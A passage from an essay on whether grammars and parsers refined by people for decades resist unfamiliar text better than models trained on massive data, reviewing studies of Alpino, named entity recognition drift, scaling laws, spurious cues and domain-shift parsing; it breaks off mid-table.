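Many of the remaining Flemish failures came from idioms missing from the dictionary, such as "op punt stellen" (to fix something). No amount of work on newspapers from the Netherlands would have added most of these idioms to the dictionary.

### People as part of the learning procedure

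Error mining is also a way of learning from data. A program goes through millions of sentences, measures where the current system fails and ranks the likely causes. A linguist then chooses which examples to work on and writes the generalisation, whereas in ordinary machine learning a formula adjusts the parameters.

The linguist can use knowledge that the corpus doesn't contain. When she sees the system fail on "We Dutch", she knows that "we teachers" works the same way and can cover both with one rule, even if "we teachers" never occurs in the text. A fitting procedure would need examples to infer the pattern. But the linguist can read only a tiny part of the list in a week, and her rule may be too broad or too narrow.

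Alpino also learns from text without a linguist's help. Plank and van Noord describe a part-of-speech tagger trained on large amounts of the parser's own output. Another component skips parsing steps that never contributed to a best analysis in text parsed earlier. Years of refinement thus made Alpino depend on more data as well as more rules.

### Twenty years of repairs

A team that makes 20 repairs a week will make 20 × 52 × 20 = 20,800 repairs in 20 years. Whether that is a lot depends on how many faults the system has and how often each one matters.

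Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Van Noord notes that the same appears to hold for grammatical constructions. Imagine a grammar with a million faults whose frequencies follow this law, and a team that always repairs the most frequent fault next. After n repairs out of N faults, the share of failures removed is about:

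(ln n + 0.58) / (ln N + 0.58)

The first year's 1,040 repairs remove 52 percent of failures. All 20,800 repairs over twenty years remove 73 percent, so the last nineteen years add 21 percentage points, and the twentieth year adds less than half a point. The figure of a million and the perfect ordering are both invented, but any distribution with a long tail of rare faults gives diminishing returns.

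The Wikipedia results show how few failures each remaining fault can account for. Alpino failed on about 590,000 of the 7 million sentences, and De Kok and colleagues found that fewer than one in six of these contained any of the 10,000 highest-ranked suspicious forms. The share would have been larger for a new grammar, whose most common faults nobody had yet repaired. At 20 repairs a week, a team would need almost ten years to work through the 10,000 forms one at a time.

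Better tools speed up the work somewhat. One measure combines how many failures the listed forms explain with how few of the forms are false leads. The iterative method reached the same level on this measure with 5,134 forms as the simple score did with 8,448.

General rules help more than individual repairs. In Flemish newspapers, 120 highly suspicious forms contained the word "wegens" (because of), among them phrases meaning "because of too wide" and "because of not profitable". Fixing them one by one would take 120 repairs and still miss "because of too heavy". De Kok and colleagues let the program replace words with their parts of speech, and it found the pattern "wegens" + preposition + adjective, which describes most of the 120 ("te", Dutch for "too", counts as a preposition here). One grammar rule could then cover these and similar phrases that had not yet occurred.

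If one in ten of the 20,800 repairs covered 100 forms and the rest covered one each, together they would cover about 227,000 forms instead of 20,800. So the proportion of general repairs matters far more than the number of years. Most of the problems on Alpino's 2002 list were gaps in single dictionary entries. Fixing some of those entries has wide effects, since a common verb occurs in many sentences, but it does little for a text with a different vocabulary.

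### When repairs interact

A new rule also applies where its author did not intend it to. As the developers extended Alpino, the average number of analyses per sentence rose, and the trained component had more wrong ones to reject. In an illustration by Plank and van Noord, 536 newspaper sentences had 45,011 analyses, an average of 84 each, even after other components had filtered out many unlikely ones. Picking an analysis at random scored 76.6 out of 100, and the trained component scored 89.4. Always choosing the best available analysis would have scored 95.7. Bad choices therefore lowered the score more than missing analyses did, and adding more rules would have addressed the smaller part of the problem.

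Extra rules can also hide faults. If the right analysis is missing but a wrong one covers the whole sentence, the parse counts as a success and error mining misses the fault. Van Noord tried to catch such cases by also counting a sentence as failed when the trained component gave its best analysis a low score. This mostly turned up sentences with words left out, because the component gives low scores to the rules for those sentences anyway.

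Some engineers conclude that people should not maintain a large set of hand-made rules. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide Google publishes for engineers, Zinkevich recommends starting a product with a simple heuristic, or rule of thumb, but warns that "a complex heuristic is unmaintainable". Once there is enough data, he would switch to a learned model, which he considers easier to update. He bases this advice on experience and gives no measurements. Google's search team, however, kept most of its signals hand-crafted so that they would be easier to repair.

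The two views are closer than they look, because Zinkevich wants to keep using the old rules. They contain much of what people have learned about the problem, so he suggests giving their output to the new model as an input. For example, a hand-made relevance score for search results can become a feature that the model weighs against others. The new model then benefits from the older system's refinement from the start.

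He also describes a weakness of learned systems that bears on the third premise. When one of their data sources stops updating, their output gets worse so gradually that nobody notices. Google's app store, Play, once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2 percent. A grammar that returns no analysis makes the problem visible, but if its rules allow a wrong analysis instead, the failure is just as hard to notice.

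### Only the survivors are left to compare

Comparisons of old and new systems can only use the old systems that still run. Suppose 100 teams each write a grammar, that 50 of the grammars are well designed and 50 are badly designed, and that refinement makes no difference to any of them. After 20 years, users have kept 40 of the good grammars and 5 of the bad ones. Almost nine in ten of the surviving grammars are good, and an observer could easily credit refinement for their quality.

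Alpino may owe some of its quality to this kind of selection. It grew out of a grammar for OVIS, a Dutch spoken dialogue system whose grammar-based parser beat a statistical one in a formal evaluation in 1999. Plank and van Noord tested Alpino after ten more years of development. If the OVIS parser had been worse and lost, its developers might have abandoned it, and it would not have been part of the later comparison.

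Van Noord's figures for 2002 and 2004 avoid the problem because they cover the same parser over a period of repair. Comparisons between an old system and a new one rarely include how well the old one performed at the start.

### Tuning learned models

Learned models also improve when people spend more effort on their settings, and a new method can look better than it is if older ones haven't had the same effort. Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan studied an example in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). Word2vec, a program Google researchers released in 2013, used a small neural network to turn words into vectors, and it seemed clearly better than older methods that count which words occur near each other. But its designers had also made several small choices, such as a correction that limits the influence of rare neighbouring words.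 When Levy and his colleagues made the same choices in the counting methods, most of the difference disappeared, and no method was consistently best.

Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom reported something similar in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018). They ran a large automatic search over the settings of several networks that predict the next word. One was the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and has since been largely replaced by the transformer. With good settings, it beat newer designs that had seemed better.

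Both results concern accuracy. Levy and his colleagues tested how well the vectors matched human judgements of similarity and solved analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Melis and his colleagues measured prediction on text held back from the collections they used for training. Neither test involved a change of domain, and two models with equal scores in one domain can behave quite differently in another. The studies show that an old method may be more accurate than its reputation suggests, but not that tuning made it more robust. In Melis's case, the tuning was also mostly a computer's search rather than rounds of people correcting errors.

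### Two decades on one test set

Long tuning might even do harm through adaptive overfitting. If researchers keep the changes that raise the score on one test set, they may gradually fit their methods to its peculiarities, and the improvements would then help less on other text.

The effects of long refinement can be studied in named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, organisations and places in a text. For almost 20 years, researchers trained and tested their systems on the same collection of Reuters news articles, introduced by a competition in 2003. The test articles date from December 1996. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) made a new test set of nearly the same number of words from Reuters articles published between 5 and 7 December 2020. While labelling, they mixed in old articles to check that they were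 applying the labels in the original style, and their labels for those articles agreed closely with the originals, with a score of 95.5.

They then tested more than 20 models, all trained on the original training articles. None had been pretrained on text from the period of the new test. They averaged five runs for most models and scored them by F1, which combines precision P, the share of marked names that are right, with recall R, the share of true names that the system found:

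F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A selection of their results shows large differences:

| Model | Year introduced | F1 on 1996 articles | F1 on 2020 articles | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford NLP | 2005 | 88.3 | 76.6 | −13.3% |
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2016 | 91.0 | 72.6 | −20.3% |
| ELMo with BiLSTM-CRF | 2018 | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.7% |
| BERT-Large | 2019 | 91.8 | 89.9 | −2.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6% |
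| LUKE | 2020 | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.1% |

Liu and Ritter fitted a line through the models' scores on the two tests and found a slope of 2.7, so a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of about 2.7 points on the new one. Overfitting would have produced a slope below one. They also shuffled all the articles in the original collection into new training and test portions and retrained the models. Most models scored slightly better than before, including nearly all of those that had done badly on the 2020 articles. The researchers tried only one reshuffle, which may have been an easy one, but both results suggest that two decades of work on one test set produced real improvements rather than overfitting.

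The main cause of the losses seems to have been the age of the pretraining text. ELMo, a neural network that supplies word vectors to other models, had learned from about a billion words of news, mostly from 2007 to 2011. Liu and Ritter pretrained it again on a billion words from 2016 to 2019. Its score rose from 87.1 to 90.8 on the 2020 articles and hardly changed on the 1996 articles. The design had not changed, so newer data alone removed most of the loss. Model size also mattered, as Google's T5 lost 2.9 percent with 60 million parameters but gained 0.7 percent with 3 billion.

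The results give the claim mixed support. The 2005 system did better on the new articles than the neural BiLSTM-CRF of 2016, although it had done worse on the old ones, so a newer system isn't always more robust. However, the models with the best scores on the new articles were recent ones pretrained on large amounts of text. The comparison also shows the refinement of a whole field's methods rather than of one system, and it included no rule-based systems. A hand-written name recogniser whose maintainers had kept adding names and patterns until 2020 would have been a better test of the claim. It might have done well, since much of what changes in the news is the people and things it covers.

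The old test set also contains labeling errors that affect the comparison. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, corrected 457 labels in it, and the three leading models they tested scored higher on the corrected version. RoBERTa's small gain on the 2020 articles may therefore come partly from cleaner labels, and the older models' losses may be slightly larger than the table shows. Rueda and colleagues also found that scores on the original test had not risen since 2021, and that models with good average scores still did poorly on some kinds of text. LUKE scored 94.4 overall but only 75.4 on economic reports made up mostly of tables.

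An LLM may also do well because it has memorised which label goes with which name. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested this by replacing the usual labels with arbitrary symbols, and concluded that this memorisation was not the main reason for the models' good results. The test answers a narrower question than Liu and Ritter's, which required articles newer than the models' training data.

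## What more training data does to robustness

The claim's third premise is that refinement prevents unforeseen failures better than training on massive data does. Much of the opposing view goes back to an experiment that Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research described in 2001 in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They wanted to build a better grammar checker. Before working on new learning methods or more sophisticated features, they trained existing methods on far more text than anyone had used for the task.

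### A billion words of examples

The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". A marker replaces each of these words, and the program uses the nearby words to choose the right one. Nobody has to label training examples by hand, because edited text nearly always contains the right word. Even so, earlier researchers had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose. They tested on a held-out million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

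They compared four learning methods. Winnow and the perceptron both give each clue, such as a nearby word, a numerical weight and adjust the weights after an error. Naive Bayes counts how often each clue appeared with each answer and combines the frequencies. The fourth method stores neighbouring words. To fill the gap in "more ___ ten", it looks up which candidate occurred most often between "more" and "ten". If that pair never occurred in training, it tries the word before the gap alone, then the word after it alone, and finally chooses the most common candidate.

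*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a second paper from the same year, gives more detail on the results. Banko and Brill compared five methods without tuning any of them. Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in text, although an earlier trial with winnow had suggested that the gains would nearly run out at about a million. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million, so Norvig's version, in which ten times more data is enough, is a little optimistic.

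The ranking of the methods also changed. The method that stores neighbouring words was among the best at a million words of training text and the worst at a billion, probably because more text couldn't make up for not using the rest of the sentence. The method that was worst at a million words improved greatly. Tests on small training sets are a poor guide to which method will do best on large ones.

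Banko and Brill, whose experiment people often cite in favour of more data, then examined a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, an informative word was present but had never occurred in the training text, so more text could have helped. In 42 percent, the clues that winnow used did not settle the choice, so correcting the error required a better method rather than more text. The remaining 1 percent were mistakes in the newspaper.

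More text also made the methods fail on the same inputs more often. Banko and Brill compared two of them and found that when one was wrong, the other was right 26 percent of the time with a million words of training text and 16 percent with a billion. Letting three methods vote improved accuracy when the training set was small but lowered it slightly when the set was largest. A second trained system therefore protects less against unforeseen errors if it has learned from the same very large body of text.

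More data did not make up for wrong labels either. In another trial, ten classifiers trained on a million words labelled additional text themselves, and Banko and Brill kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. When they kept every label, accuracy fell to 76 percent. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8 percent.

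These results measure accuracy on text from one newspaper. The training text contained other news, so the test was only moderately unfamiliar, and without a second test text we can't calculate how much accuracy drops between domains. Neither paper included a hand-written system or one that developers had corrected for years. The experiment supports Norvig's preference for more data over new learning methods, but only on a narrow task, and it doesn't test the third premise.

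### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers now summarise such curves in scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed an influential one for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gives the actual next token a probability of q, the error is −ln q, which is zero when q = 1. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and training text, because text is not perfectly predictable. A / N^α is the additional error from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is that from the limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine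 how fast these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and chose the constants that best matched the final losses. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 10 billion tokens, the data term is:

410.7 / (10¹⁰)^0.28 = 410.7 / 631 = 0.65

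With a trillion tokens it is 410.7 / 2,291 = 0.18. The loss falls by 0.47, so the model gives the actual next token a probability about 1.6 times as high on (geometric) average. The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.31 and the second by only 0.16.

Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fitted the original results poorly. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), they recovered data points from one of the original graphs and refitted the formula, obtaining a B of about 2,085 and a β of about 0.366.

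| Training text | Data term, original constants | Data term, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Under the corrected constants, more text removes the data term faster, and less of it remains at a trillion tokens.

The constants also depend on the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the formula to models that fill in a text over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. The exponents are similar, but for the same compute these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann's formula recommends. Researchers still use the formula. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it to the best settings found for each combination of model size and data, so that fit describes already tuned models.

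L measures error on text like the training text, so a low L doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose a model's error is 2 per token on ordinary sentences and 10 on sentences with a construction that occurs in one sentence in a million. If all sentences are equally long, the construction raises the average error by 8 × 0.000001, or 0.000008. The model could fail on every such sentence with no visible effect on L, yet it would be useless to someone whose texts are full of that construction.

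The formula also explains why the effects of data and model size are hard to separate. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must split it between a larger model and more text. With the original constants, the best use of ten times more compute is to make the model 2.8 times larger and the training text 3.5 times longer. Developers who follow this advice increase both at once, so if the newer model is more robust, either change could be the reason.

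### Rare constructions

More text helps most obviously with things that a smaller collection happens to lack. If a construction occurs in a sentence with probability p, and sentences are independent of one another, the probability that it appears in none of n sentences is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a construction that occurs once in a million sentences, this gives:

| Sentences | Probability that the construction is missing | Expected number of examples |
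|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 |
| 5 million | 0.7% | 5 |
| 40 million | practically zero | 40 |

At 25 words per sentence, the first row corresponds to a million words, about the size of the treebanks used to train many parsers, and the last row to Banko and Brill's billion words. A system trained on the larger collection will almost certainly have had some examples of the construction, even if no developer thought of it. Refinement also needs the construction to turn up, and then a person has to notice the failure and write a rule. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise.

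Forty examples may still be too few for a model to learn the construction, and for many tasks somebody has to label them. Banko and Brill estimated that labeling the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour, even if people only checked and corrected the output of a program that was 95 percent accurate. Pretraining largely avoids this cost because the next word in the text serves as the label.

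The kind of text matters as much as the amount. Suppose a construction occurs once in 10,000 sentences of medical reports, but only once in 100 million sentences of newspapers. The probability that it is still missing is 67 percent after 40 million newspaper sentences, but 0.7 percent after only 50,000 sentences from medical reports. The Flemish idioms that Alpino lacked are a real example of this. Repeating the same text doesn't help, because a second pass contains no new constructions.

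### Misleading cues

A model can fail because it lacks examples, but it may also have plenty and still learn a misleading cue, or proxy, from them. If new text has the same correlation, adding more of it will strengthen the evidence for the proxy.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model could do well by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. That gives the right answer for "The doctor and the actor left" and "The actor left", but the wrong one for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from templates for sentence pairs where this cue and two similar ones give the wrong answer, along with pairs where they give the right one.

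BERT and three older models were trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. BERT got about 84 percent right on ordinary test pairs. On HANS, all four models nearly always answered "yes", so they did well when the cue was right and far worse than guessing when it was wrong. BERT's pretraining on more than three billion words did not prevent this.

In the MNLI training pairs, the word cue agreed with the label 2,158 times and disagreed 261 times. A model that uses only this cue would learn that "yes" is right for 89 percent of such pairs (2,158 of 2,419). Ten times as many pairs of the same kind would leave that share at 89 percent and only make the model's estimate of it more certain.

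If a model can also use word order, however, it could use those 2,610 exceptions to learn when the cue fails. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Lifu Tu and colleagues, 2020) supports this. It found that pretrained models did better on tests like HANS mainly by generalising from the few exceptions in their training data. When exceptions were scarce, they did as badly as models trained from scratch. More data of the same kind can therefore help a good model by adding exceptions.

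Choosing the right examples improves robustness faster than simply adding more data. When McCoy and colleagues added pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, the models did much better on HANS. Grammar developers make a similar repair when they find a fault, but they write a rule, while McCoy's team wrote templates for examples. The repair may be narrow, since a model may learn the templates and still fail on other misleading cues.

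HANS shows that models rely on such cues but not how often this causes errors in ordinary text. Banko and Brill looked for errors caused by strongly misleading cues, such as "sunny" and "temperature" leading a program to choose "weather" instead of "whether", and found none in their sample. Real articles seldom contain such cues, whereas McCoy and colleagues put one in half of their pairs. In newspaper text, missing words may be the bigger problem, but misleading cues could matter more in a domain where the usual cues stop working.

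### Pretrained models on unfamiliar text

Between 2020 and 2024, several groups tested whether pretraining on large amounts of text reduces the accuracy models lose on unfamiliar text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on one collection of text and tested them on another, for instance training on full-length film reviews and testing on short snippets. Pretrained transformers such as BERT lost much less accuracy than older networks and simple word-counting models. They tested only trained systems, so the result favours more pretraining over less but does not show how a hand-written system would have done.

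Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger versions of a model were not reliably more robust than smaller ones, so size alone did not explain the improvement. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, which has nearly the same design, and they suggested that RoBERTa's more varied pretraining text was the reason. However, RoBERTa's developers had also used about ten times as much text and trained for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Liu and Ritter's later experiment with ELMo kept the amount of text constant. When they replaced old news with the same amount of newer news, most of the loss disappeared.

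For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), John Miller and colleagues made new test sets for systems that find the answer to a question in a passage. The systems were trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They did about as well as before on new Wikipedia articles, but their average F1 scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores fell little or not at all on the same questions, so the questions were not much harder.

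The models that scored higher on Wikipedia also tended to score higher in other domains. Better pretraining raised accuracy in every domain, but unlike people, the models still lost accuracy when they moved between domains.

Anas Awadalla and colleagues extended this work to more than 350 models and 16 question-answering datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022). In many cases, changing a model's design or size did not affect its effective robustness, and accuracy in the home domain alone predicted accuracy elsewhere. But pretrained models that received no examples of the task, or only a few in the prompt, were more robust than models whose parameters developers had adjusted on a full training set.

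So more data can have different effects at different stages of training. Pretraining covers many kinds of text, while a model adapted on a large set of labelled Wikipedia questions also learns what is peculiar to questions about Wikipedia. Adapting on fewer examples has the advantage only in effective robustness, and a model adapted on the full set can still be more accurate in every domain, as the invented parser A is.

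Gupta and colleagues tested models of many sizes and found that the larger ones did better, but still not well enough to count as robust. Other researchers found that BERT made trained parsers more accurate on unfamiliar text, and that trained translation systems could do very badly with little training data.

### Larger models

Developers usually choose a larger model to make better use of more text, so it matters whether size alone improves robustness. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested this in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, using a kind of noise that readers can't see. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It might cut "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", although "rob", "ust" and "ness" would spell the same word. Models are trained almost entirely on the usual division,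 but they may receive others if developers change the tokenizer after pretraining or if a typo breaks a word into unusual pieces.

Ghosh and Jyothi randomly divided the same texts in other ways and tested models in 27 languages. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to study the effect of size. The table shows two of their tasks. The last column gives the approximate loss in points, calculated by multiplying the relative drop by the usual accuracy.

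| Task | Parameters | Usual accuracy | Relative drop | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 4 billion | 47.6% | 14.6% | 7.0 |
| | 8 billion | 58.1% | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| | 14 billion | 65.3% | 10.8% | 7.1 |
| School mathematics | 4 billion | 44.3% | 21.1% | 9.3 |
| | 8 billion | 45.9% | 19.9% | 9.2 |
| | 14 billion | 45.3% | 16.2% | 7.3 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that larger models are more robust and that the gains become smaller as size increases. Their figures for questions about a passage fit this conclusion only in relative terms. The loss in points did not change, but it was a smaller share of the larger models' higher starting accuracy. In mathematics, usual accuracy hardly changed and the loss in points shrank, but most of the improvement came from the second increase in size. Robustness also improved a little on two multiple-choice tests between 8 and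 14 billion parameters, but the smallest model's results on those tests can't be used because it often failed to follow the instructions.

Accuracy losses differed more between model families than between model sizes. Averaged over six tasks, Llama 3.1 from Meta lost 23.8 percent of its accuracy and Qwen3 lost 11.4 percent, although both models have 8 billion parameters. They differ in training text, tokenizer and training procedure, any of which could explain the gap. Qwen3 lost less accuracy in English and several other widely used languages than in Basque or Hungarian. More training text may explain this, but tokenizers also divide some languages into smaller pieces than others, and Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate the two effects.

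Another comparison found no steady benefit from model size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested how easily edits to an answer change the quality rating a model gives it. Three of the rating models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, came from one developer, who had trained them all on the same 26 million comparisons between answers. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally the most robust, and the largest was the easiest to mislead with one kind of edit. Because the training comparisons were the same, this is better evidence on size than a comparison of unrelated models. The edits were ones an adversary searches for, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary changes of subject or style.

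*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader study of language models with a similar result. In that study, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues (2025), larger models were not consistently more robust to adversarial inputs, but they gained more when developers trained them specifically to resist such inputs.

Ordinary noise also makes frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, less accurate. Typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by several points in Romanou and colleagues' tests. The developers don't publish how much text they trained these models on, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much of the remaining weakness more text would remove.

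### More examples or more varied ones

A developer who knows what kind of noise to expect can add it to the training data. The developer can then control the number of examples and their variety separately, which is rarely feasible in pretraining.

Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 on 30 copies of each of 1,116 English science questions. Every copy used the usual tokens in one run, while the other run split the text into tokens in many different ways. Both runs used the same number of examples.

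| Training | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, random tokens | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

The identical copies raised accuracy on both kinds of input, but they made the relative drop larger. The varied copies raised accuracy slightly more and returned the drop to its level before the extra training. So variety prevented a loss of robustness but produced no clear gain. The benefit also carried over to other languages, although all the extra training was in English.

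In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a short program from a description. They altered the descriptions with typos, synonyms, changes of tense and similar edits. They further trained six pretrained models on 30,087 examples, with either the original or the altered descriptions.

| Further training | Solved, original descriptions | Solved, altered descriptions | Average relative drop |
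|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Original examples | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered examples | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the original examples, which contained no deliberate noise. A model that has only been pretrained may treat a description as text to continue, and the examples probably taught it to treat the description as a request. The altered examples added a smaller gain in robustness and lowered accuracy on the original descriptions by one point. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, did worse on both measures with the altered examples than with the original ones.

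Liu and colleagues then changed the size of the training set while keeping 60 percent of the examples altered. Doubling the set reduced the relative drop by 25 to 35 percent on average in four of the six models. Tripling it brought most models no further gain, though one continued to improve. With half or a quarter of the examples, all the models became less accurate and less robust. The larger sets apparently contained more altered versions of the same tasks rather than new tasks, which may be why the gains stopped so soon.

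The largest recent comparison of data quantities comes from computer vision, and its results may not carry over to language. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image-recognition models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed colours, laid patterns over the images, blurred them or used artistic versions of the same objects. They then calculated a failure rate, the share of correctly recognised images that a model got wrong after the change. At first sight, ten times more training images lowered the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points. But the models with more training data were usually larger too. When the researchers included both factors in one formula, they got:

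failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times as many images now lowered the failure rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5 points. The formula can't fully separate these effects, because few large models were trained on little data. The 36 models also differed in design and in how carefully their developers had selected the images. Meta's DINOv2 had the lowest failure rate, 10.3 percent, after training on 142 million selected images. Google models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but didn't match it.

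CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, was unusually robust to natural changes such as new photographs and sketches of familiar objects. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Alex Fang and colleagues, 2022) tested separately whether this came from the number of images, their variety, the captions or the training method. Variety explained most of it, and the other factors added little or nothing. Zimmerli and colleagues found CLIP models less robust than the size of their training sets would suggest, but many of their tests used artificial changes such as masks and blur. Varied photographs from the web do little to prepare a model for those.

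## Parsing text from unfamiliar domains

The experiments with training data mostly compared learned models with each other. For parsing, researchers have also run trained parsers and grammars refined over a long time on the same unfamiliar texts, which tests the claim more directly. A parser's labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of words it links to the right word with the right label.

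### Alpino on 23 kinds of Dutch text

Plank and van Noord knew of no earlier study on whether a change of domain hurts grammar-based or trained parsers more. Their grammar-based parser, Alpino, had been in development for ten years by 2010, with several rounds of error mining. The two trained parsers, MST and Malt, contained no rules about Dutch. MST scores every possible link between two words and picks the set of links with the highest total. Malt goes through the sentence word by word and predicts at each step what to do next.

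MST, Malt and Alpino's trained component all learned from the same newspaper sentences. The table shows each parser's LAS on held-out newspaper sentences and its average domain variation, which is the average change from that score in the new domains.

| Parser | Home LAS | Change on Wikipedia (10 domains) | Change on Dutch Parallel Corpus (13 domains) | Change on Wikipedia, no word features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
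| Alpino | 90.8 | +0.81 | +0.22 | −0.63 |
| MST | 83.6 | −2.2 | −0.27 | −11 |
| Malt | 80.0 | +0.59 | +0.40 | −4.9 |

Alpino was the most accurate parser both on newspaper text and in the new domains, and on average its accuracy did not fall outside newspaper text. Over all 23 domains, Alpino and Malt were both significantly more robust than MST, but Alpino was not significantly more robust than Malt. Malt and MST were trained on the same sentences, yet on Wikipedia the difference between them was almost as large as the difference between MST and Alpino, which has a hand-written grammar. The design of a trained parser can therefore matter about as much for robustness as whether a parser has a hand-written grammar. But Malt scored almost 11 points below Alpino on newspaper text, so it had less accuracy to lose.

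It seems odd that Alpino and Malt did better on Wikipedia than on newspaper text, their home domain. Sentence length may explain part of the difference. The Wikipedia sentences averaged 13.4 words and the newspaper sentences about 20, and shorter sentences are easier to parse. Unfamiliar words and constructions may have lowered the parsers' accuracy on Wikipedia, but the shorter sentences would then have made up for it.

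The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Plank and van Noord retrained the parsers without features that refer to particular words. The trained parsers had to rely on parts of speech and similar information. MST ended up 11 points below its newspaper baseline, while Alpino lost little. MST had apparently stored much of what it learned as weights for individual words, and a text on a new subject contains many words for which it has no weights. The experiment was easier for Alpino, however, because only its trained component lost the word features. Its grammar could still use the hand-made dictionary's information about each word, such as whether a verb takes an object.

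Plank and van Noord ran MST and Malt with their default settings. To check whether this put the two parsers at a disadvantage, they tested them on a brochure about youth healthcare from an earlier parsing competition. MST scored 82.1 and Malt 80.6, both higher than the published results used for comparison (79.2 and 78.6). But these scores depended on Alpino's part-of-speech tags. With tags from an ordinary trained tagger, Malt scored only 75.3. Trained parsers fully independent of Alpino would probably have been further behind it.

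The newspaper training set contained only 140,000 words. A parser trained on so few examples does not represent massive data well, and the result might not have held for a language with larger treebanks.

### The English Resource Grammar

Three years later, Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for English in *On Different Approaches to Syntactic Analysis Into Bi-Lexical Dependencies*, using almost five times as many training sentences and two stronger trained parsers. One, by Bohnet and Nivre, consistently beats Malt and MST. The other, the Berkeley parser, divides a sentence into nested phrases, which the researchers converted into links between words. Both learned from about 34,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*.

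The hand-written system was the English Resource Grammar (ERG). Its development began in 1993, according to *Comparing Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Models for English Resource Semantic Parsing* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021), so it was about 20 years old at the time. Like Alpino, it is part of a hybrid system, in which a component trained on the same newspaper sentences ranks the analyses that the grammar allows. In the version tested on other domains, a second trained component first discards unlikely readings of each word, which makes the parser almost six times faster but lowers accuracy by a little over one point.

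Nobody retrained or adapted the parsers for the new texts. Their LAS was:

| Text | Berkeley | Bohnet and Nivre | ERG |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* (home) | 86.7 | 86.8 | 91.6 |
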